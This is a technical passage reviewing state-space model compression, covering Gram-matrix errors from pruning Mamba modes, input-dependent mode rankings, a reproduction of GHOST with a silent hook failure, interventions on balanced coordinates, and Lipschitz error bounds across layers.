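The decay rate a_i is negative and fixed after training, while the step size Δ, the write map B and the read map C come from the current token. To produce the output, the layer multiplies each mode's state by its read weight, adds up the results together with D u(t), and multiplies the total by a gate g(t). No mode's state enters another mode's update, so the output is exactly a sum of one term per mode and one term for D. The term for mode i is

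m_i(t) = g(t) C_i(t) x_i(t)

If we drop a set of modes, the error at each token is the sum of their terms. Squaring this sum and adding up over a window of text gives

squared error = sum of G_ij over all dropped i and j, where G_ij = Σ_t m_i(t) m_j(t)

G is a Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are the output energies of the modes, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two modes reinforce or cancel each other. For 16 modes, G contains 136 different numbers, which give the error for any of the 65,536 possible sets of modes. The calculation also includes the gate, so a mode that is large only while the gate is closed gets a low energy.

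The cross terms can change which modes are cheapest to drop. Suppose three modes contribute the following to a window of two tokens:

| Mode | Token 1 | Token 2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| b | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The full output is 1 at both tokens. The cross terms are −6 for a and b, 2 for a and c, and −2 for b and c, and each counts twice in the sum. If we have to drop two modes, the options are:

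| Dropped | Sum of energies | Exact squared error |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | 6 | 2 |
| a and c | 9 | 13 |
| a and b | 13 | 1 |

If we rank modes by energy, we keep mode a and drop the other two. The output is then 2 at both tokens instead of 1, so the error is as large as the original output. Dropping the two strongest modes causes a smaller error, because their contributions nearly cancel.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so an experiment can only reveal mistakes in the code. Bhattacharya pruned modes inside running models and compared each layer's actual output error with the predicted error. The 4,464 configurations covered every layer of five models, with six windows per layer and 4, 8 or 12 modes kept. The median deviation was about one part in a million, and the largest was 36 parts in a million. The unpruned outputs came from the standard implementation. The pruned outputs came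 from the decomposition code, because the standard implementation can't mask modes separately in each channel.

The identity applies to one layer with a given input. When pruning changes the inputs to later layers, the effect on the whole model has to be measured by running the pruned model. In Mamba-2, a normalisation after the gate mixes the modes' contributions, so the identity gives the exact error only before that step.

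### How much does the best set change?

Bhattacharya used windows of 1,024 tokens from English prose, program code and technical text. For each channel, one method ranked the modes by their average energy on 96 calibration windows and kept the same top half for every later window. The other method reranked them for each of 72 evaluation windows by that window's own energies. The ratio ρ is the second method's error divided by the first's. Each error is the square root of the dropped energy summed over all channels and windows.

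For example, suppose a channel has two modes and can keep one. Their energies are 10 and 1 on code, and 1 and 10 on prose. Ignoring cross terms, keeping the same mode for both inputs drops a total energy of 1 + 10 = 11, while choosing the stronger mode for each input drops 1 + 1 = 2. This gives ρ = √(2/11), or about 0.43. If the same mode were stronger on both, ρ would be 1.

The tests covered five Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, and two Mamba-2 models. At the most affected layer of each model, ρ was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed set caused roughly twice the error of the fresh one. In the smaller Mamba models, the most affected layers were in a band a little past the middle, and ρ was close to 1 in the final layers. In the larger Mamba models and Falcon Mamba, the affected layers were scattered.

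A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the ranking depends on the kind of text. The fresh method uses the energies of the same window that it is tested on, so it would beat a fixed set even if the energies fluctuated at random. (Without cross terms it can never do worse. With them, ρ reached 1.003 in two layers.)

Bhattacharya therefore also measured how much the membership of the top half changed between two sets, by taking all the modes that appear in either set and calculating the share that appear in only one. If the top half has eight modes, replacing one gives 0.22 and replacing two gives 0.40. In the smallest Mamba model, the median was 0.29 between windows from different kinds of text and 0.22 between the two halves of a single window. Membership changed more between kinds of text than within a window in all 368 layers of the eight models. But the ratio of the first change to the second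 was 1.28 in a pilot test, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had registered in advance, and the median ratios for the eight models ranged from 1.15 to 1.32.

A small change in membership can still cause a large error if the exchanged mode is strong. Suppose the best set for a window drops a total energy of 1. If a fixed set instead keeps one mode with energy 0.2 and drops one with energy 3.2, its dropped energy is 1 − 0.2 + 3.2 = 4, so ρ = 0.5.

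### Which part of the selection mechanism changes the ranking?

The write map, the read map and the step size could each alter the ranking. Bhattacharya fixed one of the three at its average over the corpus and recalculated each layer's mode contributions. The table shows the median ρ over the most affected band of layers in Mamba and over all layers in Mamba-2.

| Fixed at its average | Mamba 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
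|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With a fixed write map, a fixed set of modes does almost as well as one chosen afresh for each input. Fixing the step size hardly changes anything. All modes in a channel share the same step size, so it scales their writes equally and can favour some modes only through their decay. For modes with decay rates of −1 and −16, raising the step size Δ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the retained share from 99% to 90% in the first and from 85% to 20% in the second. The experiment suggests that such differences do little to reorder the modes, although the step size still determines how long the channel as a whole retains information. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) calls the step size Mamba's "selection gate": a large one nearly resets the state in favour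 of the current token, and a small one preserves it.

The write map accounts for only part of the drop in ρ. When Bhattacharya fixed the read map and the step size and let only the write map vary, ρ was 0.87. Bhattacharya calls the write map "largely sufficient" on this basis, but that is only about a third of the drop from 0.96 to 0.70.

Averaging the write map can also cancel out a mode's writes. If a mode receives +1 from half the tokens and −1 from the other half, its average write is zero, so it drops to the bottom of the ranking in every window. Bhattacharya rescaled the layer's total energy to its original value and ρ stayed at 0.97, but rescaling can't restore a mode whose writes have cancelled. Replacing each write vector with one from an unrelated text would be a better control, because it would keep the variation and remove only its connection to the context.

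The slowest modes move in and out of the top half most often. A mode that is in the top half in a share p of windows has an instability of 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if the mode is always in or always out and 1 if it is in half the time. Instability was about 0.28 for fast modes and 0.78 for the slowest tenth in both the 130-million and 790-million-parameter models. A mode with an instability of 0.28 is on its usual side of the cutoff in about 92% of windows, compared with about 73% for a mode with 0.78. The slow modes also had over ten times the median energy of the fast ones. Bhattacharya attributes the instability to slow modes adding up writes over long stretches of text, which makes their content depend on the context.

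Some modes may be weak on nearly every input. *PerfMamba* (2025), which prunes states by their activity, found that some states have low activity on most inputs, especially in early and late layers. This fits the stable rankings in the final layers of the smaller Mamba models.

### Fixed rankings compared on Mamba

Bhattacharya then pruned half the modes throughout each model and measured perplexity, using three fixed rankings and the fresh choice for each window:

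- The energy ranking uses each mode's average output energy on the calibration windows.
- The per-mode Hankel score combines two separate averages for each mode, one for how strongly the model writes to it and one for how strongly the model reads it.
- The LAST-style ranking takes these Hankel scores and normalises them within each layer as LAST does, so some layers keep more modes than others.

| Model | Unpruned | Energy | Per-mode Hankel | LAST-style | Same-window choice |
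|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 14.52 | 25.78 | 11.84 |
| Mamba 790M | 8.05 | 8.78 | 9.29 | 12.23 | 7.75 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 7.52 | 8.25 | 8.49 | 8.62 | 7.31 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 7.64 | 8.41 | 6.66 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 4.44 |

On the smallest model, all three fixed rankings did much better than random deletion, which gave a perplexity of 127. A ranking by step-size activity gave 52.5. With a quarter of the modes left, perplexity was 19.8 with the energy ranking, 20.8 with the Hankel score and 234 with the LAST-style ranking, which had removed too much of some layers.

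The Hankel score may do worse than plain energy because it averages writing and reading separately. Suppose a mode's state is 2 at tokens where its read weight is 0, and 0 at tokens where its read weight is 2. Both averages are high, but the mode never contributes to the output. The energy ranking multiplies state and read weight at each token before averaging, so it gives this mode a score of zero.

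We can learn little about balanced truncation from these results. The Hankel score rates single modes, not balanced directions, and the experiment never changes coordinates, so it can't show how well truncation along those directions would have worked. The experiment also doesn't test the original LAST, which ranks modes by their H-infinity norms. Those norms don't exist for a system that changes with every token, so Bhattacharya had to substitute another score. The poor results therefore don't contradict LAST's results on S5, the kind of model LAST was designed for.

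### Why the same-window choice is only an upper limit

The same-window choice needs two passes. The first runs the complete model over a window and measures the energy of each mode. The second prunes the model and scores its predictions on the same window. This saves no computation, because the complete model has already processed the text. The choice of modes also depends on the tokens that the pruned model must predict.

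This leak could be large. There are 12,870 ways to keep 8 modes out of 16, so the choice in one channel can carry nearly 14 bits of information. At a perplexity of 12.38, a window of 1,024 tokens contains about 3,700 bits, so the choices in fewer than 300 channels could encode all of it. A single layer has more than a thousand channels. The selection rule surely doesn't encode the text this efficiently, but even a small leak could explain why the pruned models had lower perplexity than the complete ones.

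A control experiment supports this explanation. Bhattacharya chose the modes on the first 512 tokens of each window and measured perplexity only on the rest:

| Model | Unpruned | Fixed energy ranking | Chosen on first half | Chosen on whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 10.37 | 12.19 | 11.69 | 10.14 |
| Mamba 790M | 6.78 | 7.49 | 7.33 | 6.60 |

The advantage over the unpruned model disappeared. Choosing states on the first half recovered about 25% of the same-window improvement over the fixed ranking in the smaller model and 18% in the larger one.

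Other selectors that didn't use the scored tokens recovered even less. Choosing modes from the first 256 tokens recovered 2 to 6%, or 5 to 9% with a correction for modes that build up slowly. Using a separate fixed set of modes for prose, code and technical text also recovered 2 to 6%, even though a simple linear classifier could identify the kind of text from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy. So the ranking differs between kinds of text, but most of the possible improvement comes from changes within a single text, over a few hundred tokens.

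How much a fixed set hurts accuracy also depends on the task. On LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction, removing half the modes with the energy ranking lowered the 790-million-parameter model's accuracy from 63% to 41%. Choosing the modes using the scored passage itself recovered 86% of that drop, with the same leak as before. The same pruning had almost no effect on PIQA and ARC-easy, two multiple-choice tests that need little long-range memory.

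### Do balanced directions depend on the calibration text?

Shang and colleagues tested how much the directions that BASS keeps in Mamba-2 depend on the text sample. When they kept 64 of 128 directions, the subspaces from different samples had an overlap of 0.76 to 0.91, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones 0.5. The Hankel singular values (HSVs) changed little between samples, but individual directions rotated by up to 90 degrees, as one would expect where neighbouring HSVs are nearly equal.

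The text had a larger effect on the cost of truncation. The table shows the rise in perplexity with half the state kept and the same rank in every layer:

| Calibration text | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text (the standard method) | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Validation text | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| The text used for scoring | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Switching from one sample of Wikipedia to another made little difference, but calibrating on the scored text cut the performance loss by at least half. Shang and colleagues included the calibration on scored text only to measure the effect of the leak. The result suggests that rotating the coordinates doesn't remove the dependence on the input, but they didn't choose directions separately for each window, so the figures can't be compared directly with ρ.

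### Rerunning GHOST

Bhattacharya also ran the released GHOST code on two Mamba-2 models, removing half the state. These are the perplexities on the same mixture of prose, code and technical text as before:

| Method | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 12.30 | 8.07 |
| Fixed energy ranking | 13.58 | 8.53 |
| GHOST, its own calibration text | 13.98 | 8.77 |
| GHOST, Bhattacharya's calibration text | 13.86 | 8.71 |
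| Same-window choice | 11.00 | 7.33 |

Changing the calibration text accounts for little of GHOST's deficit. Input-dependent ranking can't explain why GHOST did slightly worse than the energy ranking, because both keep a fixed set. GHOST may have done worse because it must delete the same columns from every head in a group. Bhattacharya's ranking keeps a separate set for each channel in Mamba, and would have the same advantage here if it does so in Mamba-2.

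In the rerun, GHOST raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 3.2 for the smaller model and 1.16 for the larger one, almost the same as the 3.21 and 1.16 that Menezes and Kyrillidis published. Shang and colleagues also reran the smaller model and got an increase of 3.14, so GHOST's main result at this pruning level is reproducible.

However, the released code can fail silently. It collects its scores by attaching measuring functions, called hooks, to the ordinary implementation of Mamba-2 in the Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library switches to a second implementation, which uses optimised GPU routines called fused kernels, whenever those kernels are installed. The hooks then never run, and the code prunes nothing. Bhattacharya confirmed this, forced the library to use the ordinary implementation, and checked that GHOST had then set 50.0% of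 the state to zero.

Shang and colleagues suspect a related failure in one of the published comparisons. Menezes and Kyrillidis reported a perplexity of 13.94 for the gradient-based method on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with half the state removed, slightly better than GHOST's. The rerun gave 539. Shang and colleagues point out that the code skips any layer for which it has no gradients, and conclude that the original run probably pruned nothing. That run must have changed something, since the unpruned model scored 13.17, but it may have skipped many layers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result is poor evidence that gradients rank Mamba-2's columns better than GHOST does.

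## Is a low-ranked direction inert under every kind of intervention?

The pruning experiments so far all remove state permanently. Someone studying a trained model might instead clear a direction at a single token, or write a value into it to see how the output responds. These tests can give different results for the same direction, even in a single LTI layer, where the ranking doesn't change with the input.

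### Five interventions on one coordinate

Take an LTI layer in balanced coordinates and choose one coordinate of its state. There are at least five ways to intervene on it:

- *Clearing* sets the coordinate to zero at one step, after which the recurrence runs on as usual.
- *Deleting* holds it at zero at every step, which is the same as balanced truncation.
- *Hiding* removes it from the readout but lets it keep running and feeding the other coordinates.
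- *Averaging* replaces it with its average over some data.
- *Pushing* adds a chosen amount to it at one step.

All of these except pushing are forms of ablation. The effect of an intervention may not appear immediately. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, replaces activations at one token position and measures the change in the model's prediction at that same position. In a recurrence, such a measurement can miss the whole effect. In the earlier sum-and-difference example, the readout does not use the difference coordinate d, so adding 1 to d changes the output by 0 at that step, then by 0.2, 0.28 and 0.30 at the next three steps.

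The two-mode layer with multipliers 0.9 and 0.5 shows how much the choice of intervention matters. When the input is held at 1, the layer's output settles at 12, and its weaker balanced coordinate, which has an HSV of 0.62, settles at −1.78.

| Intervention on the weaker coordinate | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Clearing | 13.01 at that step, eventually 12 again |
| Deleting | 10.96 |
| Hiding | 13.01 |
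| Averaging | 12.00 |
| Pushing by +1 | 12.57 at that step, eventually 12 again |

Hiding the coordinate raises the output, but deleting it lowers the output. The readout multiplies the coordinate by 0.57, giving a contribution of −1.01, so hiding the coordinate raises the output by 1.01. Deleting it removes that contribution too, but also removes the 0.24 that the coordinate adds to the stronger one at every step. The stronger coordinate then settles at 8.46 instead of 10.04, which lowers the output by 2.05, for a net fall of 1.04.

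In general, deleting a set of coordinates x₂ causes error in two ways. The readout no longer receives the contribution C₂x₂, and the kept coordinates no longer receive the input A₁₂x₂. If A₁₂ is zero, as it is between the modes of a diagonal layer, hiding x₂ from the readout produces the same output as deleting it.

### What clearing a coordinate once can change

Stykel, in *Balanced truncation model reduction*, splits time at a single moment, counting input energy before it and output energy after it. Clearing fits this split exactly, so the two Gramians bound its effect.

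Suppose the layer started from rest and has received inputs with total energy E. In balanced coordinates, reaching a state x takes an energy of at least x₁²/σ₁ + x₂²/σ₂ + …, so this sum is at most E. No term in it is negative, which means that each one is also at most E:

xᵢ² ≤ σᵢE

Because the layer is linear, clearing xᵢ changes the later outputs by exactly what the layer would output if it started with −xᵢ in that coordinate, zeros elsewhere and no further input. The energy of that response is σᵢxᵢ². Combining the two facts gives

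energy of the change = σᵢxᵢ² ≤ σᵢ²E

The energy norm of the change is therefore at most σᵢ times the norm of the past input. An input that reaches coordinate i alone with the least possible energy attains this limit. Hiding changes each output by the first term of the response that clearing would cause at that step, so the limit also applies to the change in each individual output.

The same argument covers clearing the whole tail of coordinates after the r-th. Q is diagonal in balanced coordinates, so their output energies add up without cross terms:

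σᵣ₊₁xᵣ₊₁² + … + σₙxₙ² ≤ σᵣ₊₁² (xᵣ₊₁²/σᵣ₊₁ + … + xₙ²/σₙ) ≤ σᵣ₊₁²E

Clearing the tail once changes the later output by at most σᵣ₊₁ times the norm of the past input, however many coordinates the tail contains. Clearing the entire state changes it by at most σ₁ times that norm, and Stanford's notes call σ₁ the Hankel norm.

For comparison, the bound for permanently deleting the tail is twice the sum of its HSVs. Lecture notes from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, include a continuous-time system with HSVs of 1.984, 1.918, 0.751, 0.329, 0.148 and 0.004. Both bounds take the same form in continuous time. Clearing the last three coordinates once changes the output by at most 0.329 times the past input, while the bound for deleting them is 0.962. The gap grows with the length of the tail. If 50 discarded HSVs are all close to 0.1 but slightly different, the two bounds are about 0.1 and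 10.

Part of the gap comes from repetition. A single mode with λ = 0.9 and an HSV of 2.63 has no other coordinates to affect, yet deleting it can cause an error of 5, because deletion removes its contribution from every output, not only from those after one moment. However, repetition alone can at most double the limit.

The rest comes from coupling between coordinates. If the balanced coordinates never feed each other, they must receive input from perpendicular combinations of input channels and contribute to perpendicular combinations of output channels. Deleting the tail then causes an error of at most 2σᵣ₊₁, because the errors can't reinforce each other. With coupling, deleting a coordinate also disturbs the kept ones, which carry the disturbance forward and mix it with the effects of other deletions. The truncation bound must therefore allow for the errors adding up.

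### Pushing a direction that inputs rarely reach

The limit on clearing depends on the input having put the value there. A push bypasses the input, so this limit doesn't apply. Consider three separate channels, each with one mode and a multiplier of 0.9:

| | Ordinary | Hard to reach | Hard to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write weight | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Read weight | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| P | 5.26 | 0.000526 | 526 |
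| Q | 5.26 | 526 | 0.000526 |
| HSV | 5.26 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Typical size of output lost by deletion | 2.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Immediate output change from adding 1 to the state | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

The typical size in the table is the standard deviation when the input is random noise with variance 1. By this measure, deleting either low-ranked channel changes the output a tenth as much as deleting the ordinary one. But adding 1 to the state of the hard-to-reach channel changes its output ten times as much as adding 1 does in the ordinary channel. In the hard-to-observe channel, adding 1 has almost no effect on the output.

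A low HSV can therefore mean that a direction is hard to reach, hard to observe, or both. Balanced coordinates don't show which, because balancing rescales the state until P and Q are equal. In the hard-to-reach channel, one balanced unit corresponds to about 0.032 in the model's stored state, so adding 1 to the stored state moves it by about 32 balanced units.

The low-ranked channels also compute the same function and differ only in the units of their state. Whether a direction is hard to reach or hard to observe therefore depends on how we measure the size of a push. If a DSS layer stores only the product of each mode's write and read weights, we can't tell which it is from the weights, because the scale of the state depends on the implementation. The LRU's normalisation gives its modes similar diagonal entries in P at the start of training, so a low isolated HSV at that point mostly means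 that the mode is hard to observe. Training can change this by altering the write weights.

In the extreme case, a mode with zero write weight and a large read weight has a Hankel singular value of zero, but any perturbation along it appears in the output. *Projection-free approximate balanced truncation of large unstable systems* (2015) notes that a nearly uncontrollable state is negligible only "as long as x(0) = 0".

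*Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (2021) defines observability by the output that follows from a state, however the system reached that state, so observability has no such condition. Adding a push v to the state therefore changes the later output by a signal with energy exactly v\*Qv, whatever the input was before or after. A direction is inert under pushes of every size only if v\*Qv is zero. If v\*Qv is small but nonzero for a unit push, a large enough push in the same direction still has a large effect.

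Rounding can also push a state unintentionally. If software rounds every stored state to the nearest 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.005. An error of that size shifts the next output by up to 0.05 in the hard-to-reach channel, about a fifth of the output's typical size, but by at most 0.00005 in the hard-to-observe channel. Scaling the rounding grid to the range of each state would remove the difference.

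Swapping in a coordinate's value from another input is safer than setting it to an arbitrary value, because a low HSV limits the effect of the swap but not of the arbitrary value. The swapped-in value also had to come through the layer's input, so if both inputs have an energy of at most E, the two values of coordinate i differ by at most 2√(σᵢE). The swap therefore changes the later output by at most 2σᵢ√E in norm.

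The Gramians and HSVs thus answer different questions about a direction:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| How far can inputs move the state along it? | P |
| How much output energy follows a push of a given size? | Q, in the coordinates that define the size of the push |
| How much can clearing it once change later outputs? | Its HSV |
| How large an error can deleting it with the rest of the tail cause? | The sum of the tail's HSVs gives an upper bound |

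### Zero or the average?

Setting a coordinate to zero can have a much larger effect than replacing it with its mean when that mean is large relative to the coordinate's variation. If the mean is μ and the variance is s², the average energy of the change from intervening at one step is σᵢ(μ² + s²) for zeroing and σᵢs² for mean replacement. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the energy is about 400 times as large for zeroing. The difference could also be large in Mamba-2, where Shang and colleagues found that a direction close to a running average held most of the state's energy in a typical head.

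The HSV doesn't show how large the constant part is, because P describes the state's variance under zero-mean random noise. If that noise has variance 1, the state of a mode with λ = 0.99 and a write weight of 1 has a standard deviation of 7.1. A constant input of 1 brings the state of the same mode to 100.

Holding a coordinate at its average at every step is equivalent to truncating the layer and adding one constant to the kept coordinates and another to the output, so the effect of the coordinate's variation is lost. In the two-mode example, this causes no error while the input stays at 1. If the input then rises to 2, the weaker coordinate should move to −3.57 but is held at −1.78. The output settles at 22.96 instead of 24, an error of 1.04, which is as large as the error from deleting the coordinate when the input is 1.

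Averaging can also do more damage than clearing if the average includes steps at which the state had very different values. On a constant input of 1, the mode with λ = 0.99 is only 9.6 after ten steps, while its average over the first 1,000 steps is about 90. Replacing the state with this average at step ten shifts it by about 80, whereas clearing shifts it by 9.6. Using a separate average for each position in the sequence avoids this problem.

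If replacing a coordinate with its average has little effect, the coordinate can be removed during compression, provided the layer can store the resulting constants as biases. In an audit, the same result shows only that the coordinate's variation had little effect on the data tested. A later gate may still depend on the coordinate's constant part.

### Has anyone compared the ranking with single ablations?

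No published experiment seems to have ablated balanced directions one at a time in a trained S4, S5 or LRU model and compared each effect with the direction's HSV. If each direction were ablated by clearing it, the comparison would partly test how well random noise stands in for real inputs. Clearing direction i changes the layer's output by an average energy of σᵢ times the average of xᵢ². With independent random inputs of variance 1, the average of xᵢ² is σᵢ, so the effects follow the order of the HSVs. With real text or pixels, the order could change because some coordinates with low HSVs may be larger than under random noise and some with high HSVs may be smaller.

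In the closest test, Chahine and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked, random or highest-ranked directions of a one-layer LRU during training. Each of the four cuts kept 59.5% of the state, so the first removed about 104 of 256 directions at once. Deleting the lowest-ranked directions did the least damage, which supports the ranking of large groups under permanent deletion. However, the experiment can't show whether a direction ranked 200th matters less than one ranked 180th. Schwerdtner and colleagues also deleted whole tails of the ranking at once.

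Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, measured reachability and observability separately in feedforward image classifiers. These have no recurrence, so the layers take the place of time steps. P is the covariance of a layer's activations on sample images, and Q measures how sensitive the class scores are to those activations. A third test combines the two, as balancing does. For each test, they kept enough directions in every layer to hold 99.99% of the sum of the relevant eigenvalues and set the rest to their average. On MNIST digits, this gave:

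| Test used to choose directions | Directions kept | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 96.60% | 0.199 |
| Reachability | 998 | 96.60% | 0.200 |
| Observability | 661 | 96.60% | 0.199 |
| Both combined | 277 | 96.00% | 0.254 |

Only the observability test is relevant to pushes, and it kept 384 more directions than the combined test. The combined test therefore probably removed many directions that the images rarely excite but that would affect the class scores if pushed. Hamadouche and Hussain didn't push the activations along these directions, but they warn that the method may underestimate directions that become important when the data change.

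The combined test also raised the loss by 27%, although accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The ranking may not be the only cause, because Hamadouche and Hussain project orthogonally onto the kept directions, as BASS does, instead of using the two sets of vectors that balanced truncation requires. In a separate comparison, pruning whole neurons to the same layer widths lowered accuracy to 34.5% before retraining. That comparison changes two things at once, since pruning removes individual neurons instead of mixtures of neurons and replaces what it removes with zeros instead of averages.

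Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, computed Gramians and HSVs for two tiny feedforward networks but ablated nothing. Still, the numbers printed for the smaller network, which has four hidden neurons, are enough to work out how much a small push to each neuron would change the output:

| Neuron | Moon's importance score | Output change per unit of push |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.191 | 0.27 |
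| Layer 1, second | 0.020 | −0.37 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.002 | −0.44 |

The neuron with the highest score has the weakest effect when pushed, and the one Moon describes as almost irrelevant to the dominant pathway has the second strongest effect. Moon's linear model leaves out the connections from the first layer to the second, so both first-layer neurons get an observability of zero even though they affect the output through the second layer. Because the network has only one input, the score ranks the neurons only by how strongly that input drives them.

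## Does a small error in one layer stay small at the model's output?

The truncation bound limits the error in the output of one linear system. That output then passes through an activation function, a gate, a skip connection and every later block, and each of these stages can shrink or enlarge the error.

### Gates, normalisation and skip connections

A gate can shrink an error or amplify it. If truncation changes a feature from 10 to 10.1 and the gate multiplies it by 0.5, the error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. With a nearly closed gate, at 0.001, it shrinks to 0.0001. But the block computes the gate's value from the same features, so truncation can change that value too. A typical gate is a sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 where its value is 0.5. If the error moves the sigmoid's input by 0.1, the gate moves by about 0.025, which changes the gated output for a feature of 10 by about 0.25. This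 change grows with the feature, so the amplification has no fixed limit unless something limits the features.

Normalisation divides a vector by its typical size, so the next layer's inputs have size about 1. If the vector has a typical size of 0.02 and truncation causes an error of 0.005, normalisation multiplies both by 50, and the error becomes about 0.25. In a vector of typical size 20, the same error would shrink to 0.00025. The direction of the error also matters. If truncation makes every entry of the vector 25% smaller, layer normalisation restores the original size and the error disappears.

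Gwak and colleagues used batch normalisation in all their S5 models. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed factor based on the training data. It therefore amplifies errors in channels whose values were usually small during training, and it doesn't correct a vector that truncation has shrunk.

In S5, each block starts with normalisation, after the previous block's skip connection has added that block's input to its output. Suppose that input has a typical size of 1, and the output has a size of 0.02 and an error of 0.005, as before. Their sum has a size of about 1, so normalisation leaves the error at about 0.005, which is 0.5% of the signal instead of 25%.

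The skip connection dilutes the error but doesn't remove it. A later layer whose weights isolate the small contribution still receives it with a 25% error. A skip connection can also increase the relative error. If a block's input is 1 and its output is −0.98, their sum is 0.02, so an error of 0.005 is 0.5% of the output but 25% of the sum.

### Multiplying the worst cases

The usual way to bound an error across many stages is with Lipschitz constants. A stage's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a direct measure of sensitivity to changes in the input. For a linear layer, it is the H-infinity norm. For a block that adds its input x to a function f(x), it is at most 1 plus the constant of f. The combined constant of consecutive stages is at most the product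 of their individual constants.

If truncation changes a layer's output by at most ε, the model's output changes by at most ε times the product of the later stages' Lipschitz constants. This bound is usually far too large, because it multiplies the stages' largest gains even when different inputs produce them. For example, take two linear layers with one mode each, λ = 0.9 in the first and λ = −0.9 in the second, and weights of 1. Each has a peak gain of 10, so the product is 100. But the first layer amplifies constant inputs most, while the second most amplifies inputs that alternate in sign, so the largest gain of the two together is only 5.26.

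*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) also calls the product typically pessimistic. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) note in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* that calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Their method gives upper bounds for networks that include state-space and residual layers, but they say that scaling the tightest bounds to deep state-of-the-art networks is an open problem.

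### The whole-network bounds for LAST and AIRE-Prune

Gwak and colleagues use a product of this kind to justify LAST. Suppose we delete one mode from one layer. The layer's input is at most the model's input times the peak gains of all the earlier layers. The deleted mode contributes at most its own peak gain times that input, and the later layers multiply the resulting error by at most their peak gains. So the error at the output is at most

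(peak gain of the deleted mode) × (peak gains of all the other layers) × (norm of the model's input)

The published version of the bound squares every term. Without the squares, if six layers each have a peak gain of 10, deleting a mode with a peak gain of 0.01 gives a bound of 1,000 times the input norm. This is useless as a guarantee, but it can still help to compare modes. The bound equals the mode's share of its layer's peak gain times a product that is the same for every mode, so Gwak and colleagues can rank the modes without calculating that product.

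The proof covers a simpler network than the ones that were pruned. It assumes stable diagonal layers, each followed only by an activation function, without normalisation, gates or skip connections. It also assumes that the activation function, GELU, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but GELU's slope reaches 1.13 at an input of about 1.4. An error in the first of six layers passes through six of these functions, each of which can amplify it by a factor of 1.13, so the bound should be about twice as large.

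In the appendix to AIRE-Prune, Padhy and colleagues announce a bound for a whole network with skip connections, but they prove one only for a single layer. Neither group evaluates the constants on a trained model, and no one seems to have published such a calculation for S4, S5 or Mamba.

Tighter bounds are available for networks designed to have them. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) pass a weighting matrix from each state-space layer to the next, so the bound accounts for which directions the next layer amplifies. They searched for the worst inputs and weights in networks with up to eight layers and 32 states per layer, and found amplification within 0.4% of the guaranteed limit. Some networks of this design therefore nearly reach the limit, but a trained one may stay well below it. In two-layer models with a limit of 10, trained on three small prediction tasks, the measured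 amplification was 1.1, 1.9 and 6.0.

LipSSM can't certify an existing S5 model, because its guarantee comes from a special parameterisation used during training. LipSSM also has no gates or skip connections, and its activation functions must have slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes GELU. Yoshino and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

*L2RU* (Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) also fixes a limit before training, but on the model's gain, the ratio of output size to input size. For a nonlinear model, a limit on gain alone doesn't bound a truncation error. For example, the function x sin x is never larger in size than x, yet its slope reaches about 100 near x = 100, so two similar inputs can give very different outputs.

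### Real inputs are not white noise

The other problem is with the layer's input. The Gramian P describes the state's covariance only when the input is white noise, meaning independent random values of equal variance. Padhy and colleagues call their energy score a typical-case measure partly because white noise excites all frequencies equally. Image data isn't white noise, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and so do the features that a layer computes from them.

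Suppose a layer has two modes, both with a write weight of 1. The first has λ = −0.9 and a read weight of 1, and the second has λ = 0.9 and a read weight of 0.5. Suppose also that the input changes from white noise to a smooth signal with the same variance, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise.

| Mode | HSV taken alone | Output variance, white noise | Output variance, smooth input |
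|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −0.9 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0.55 |
| λ = 0.9 | 2.63 | 1.32 | 12.5 |

The Hankel singular values rank the first mode higher, which is correct for white noise. For the smooth input, however, the second mode contributes over twenty times as much output variance as the first, so deleting the lower-ranked mode would remove most of the output.

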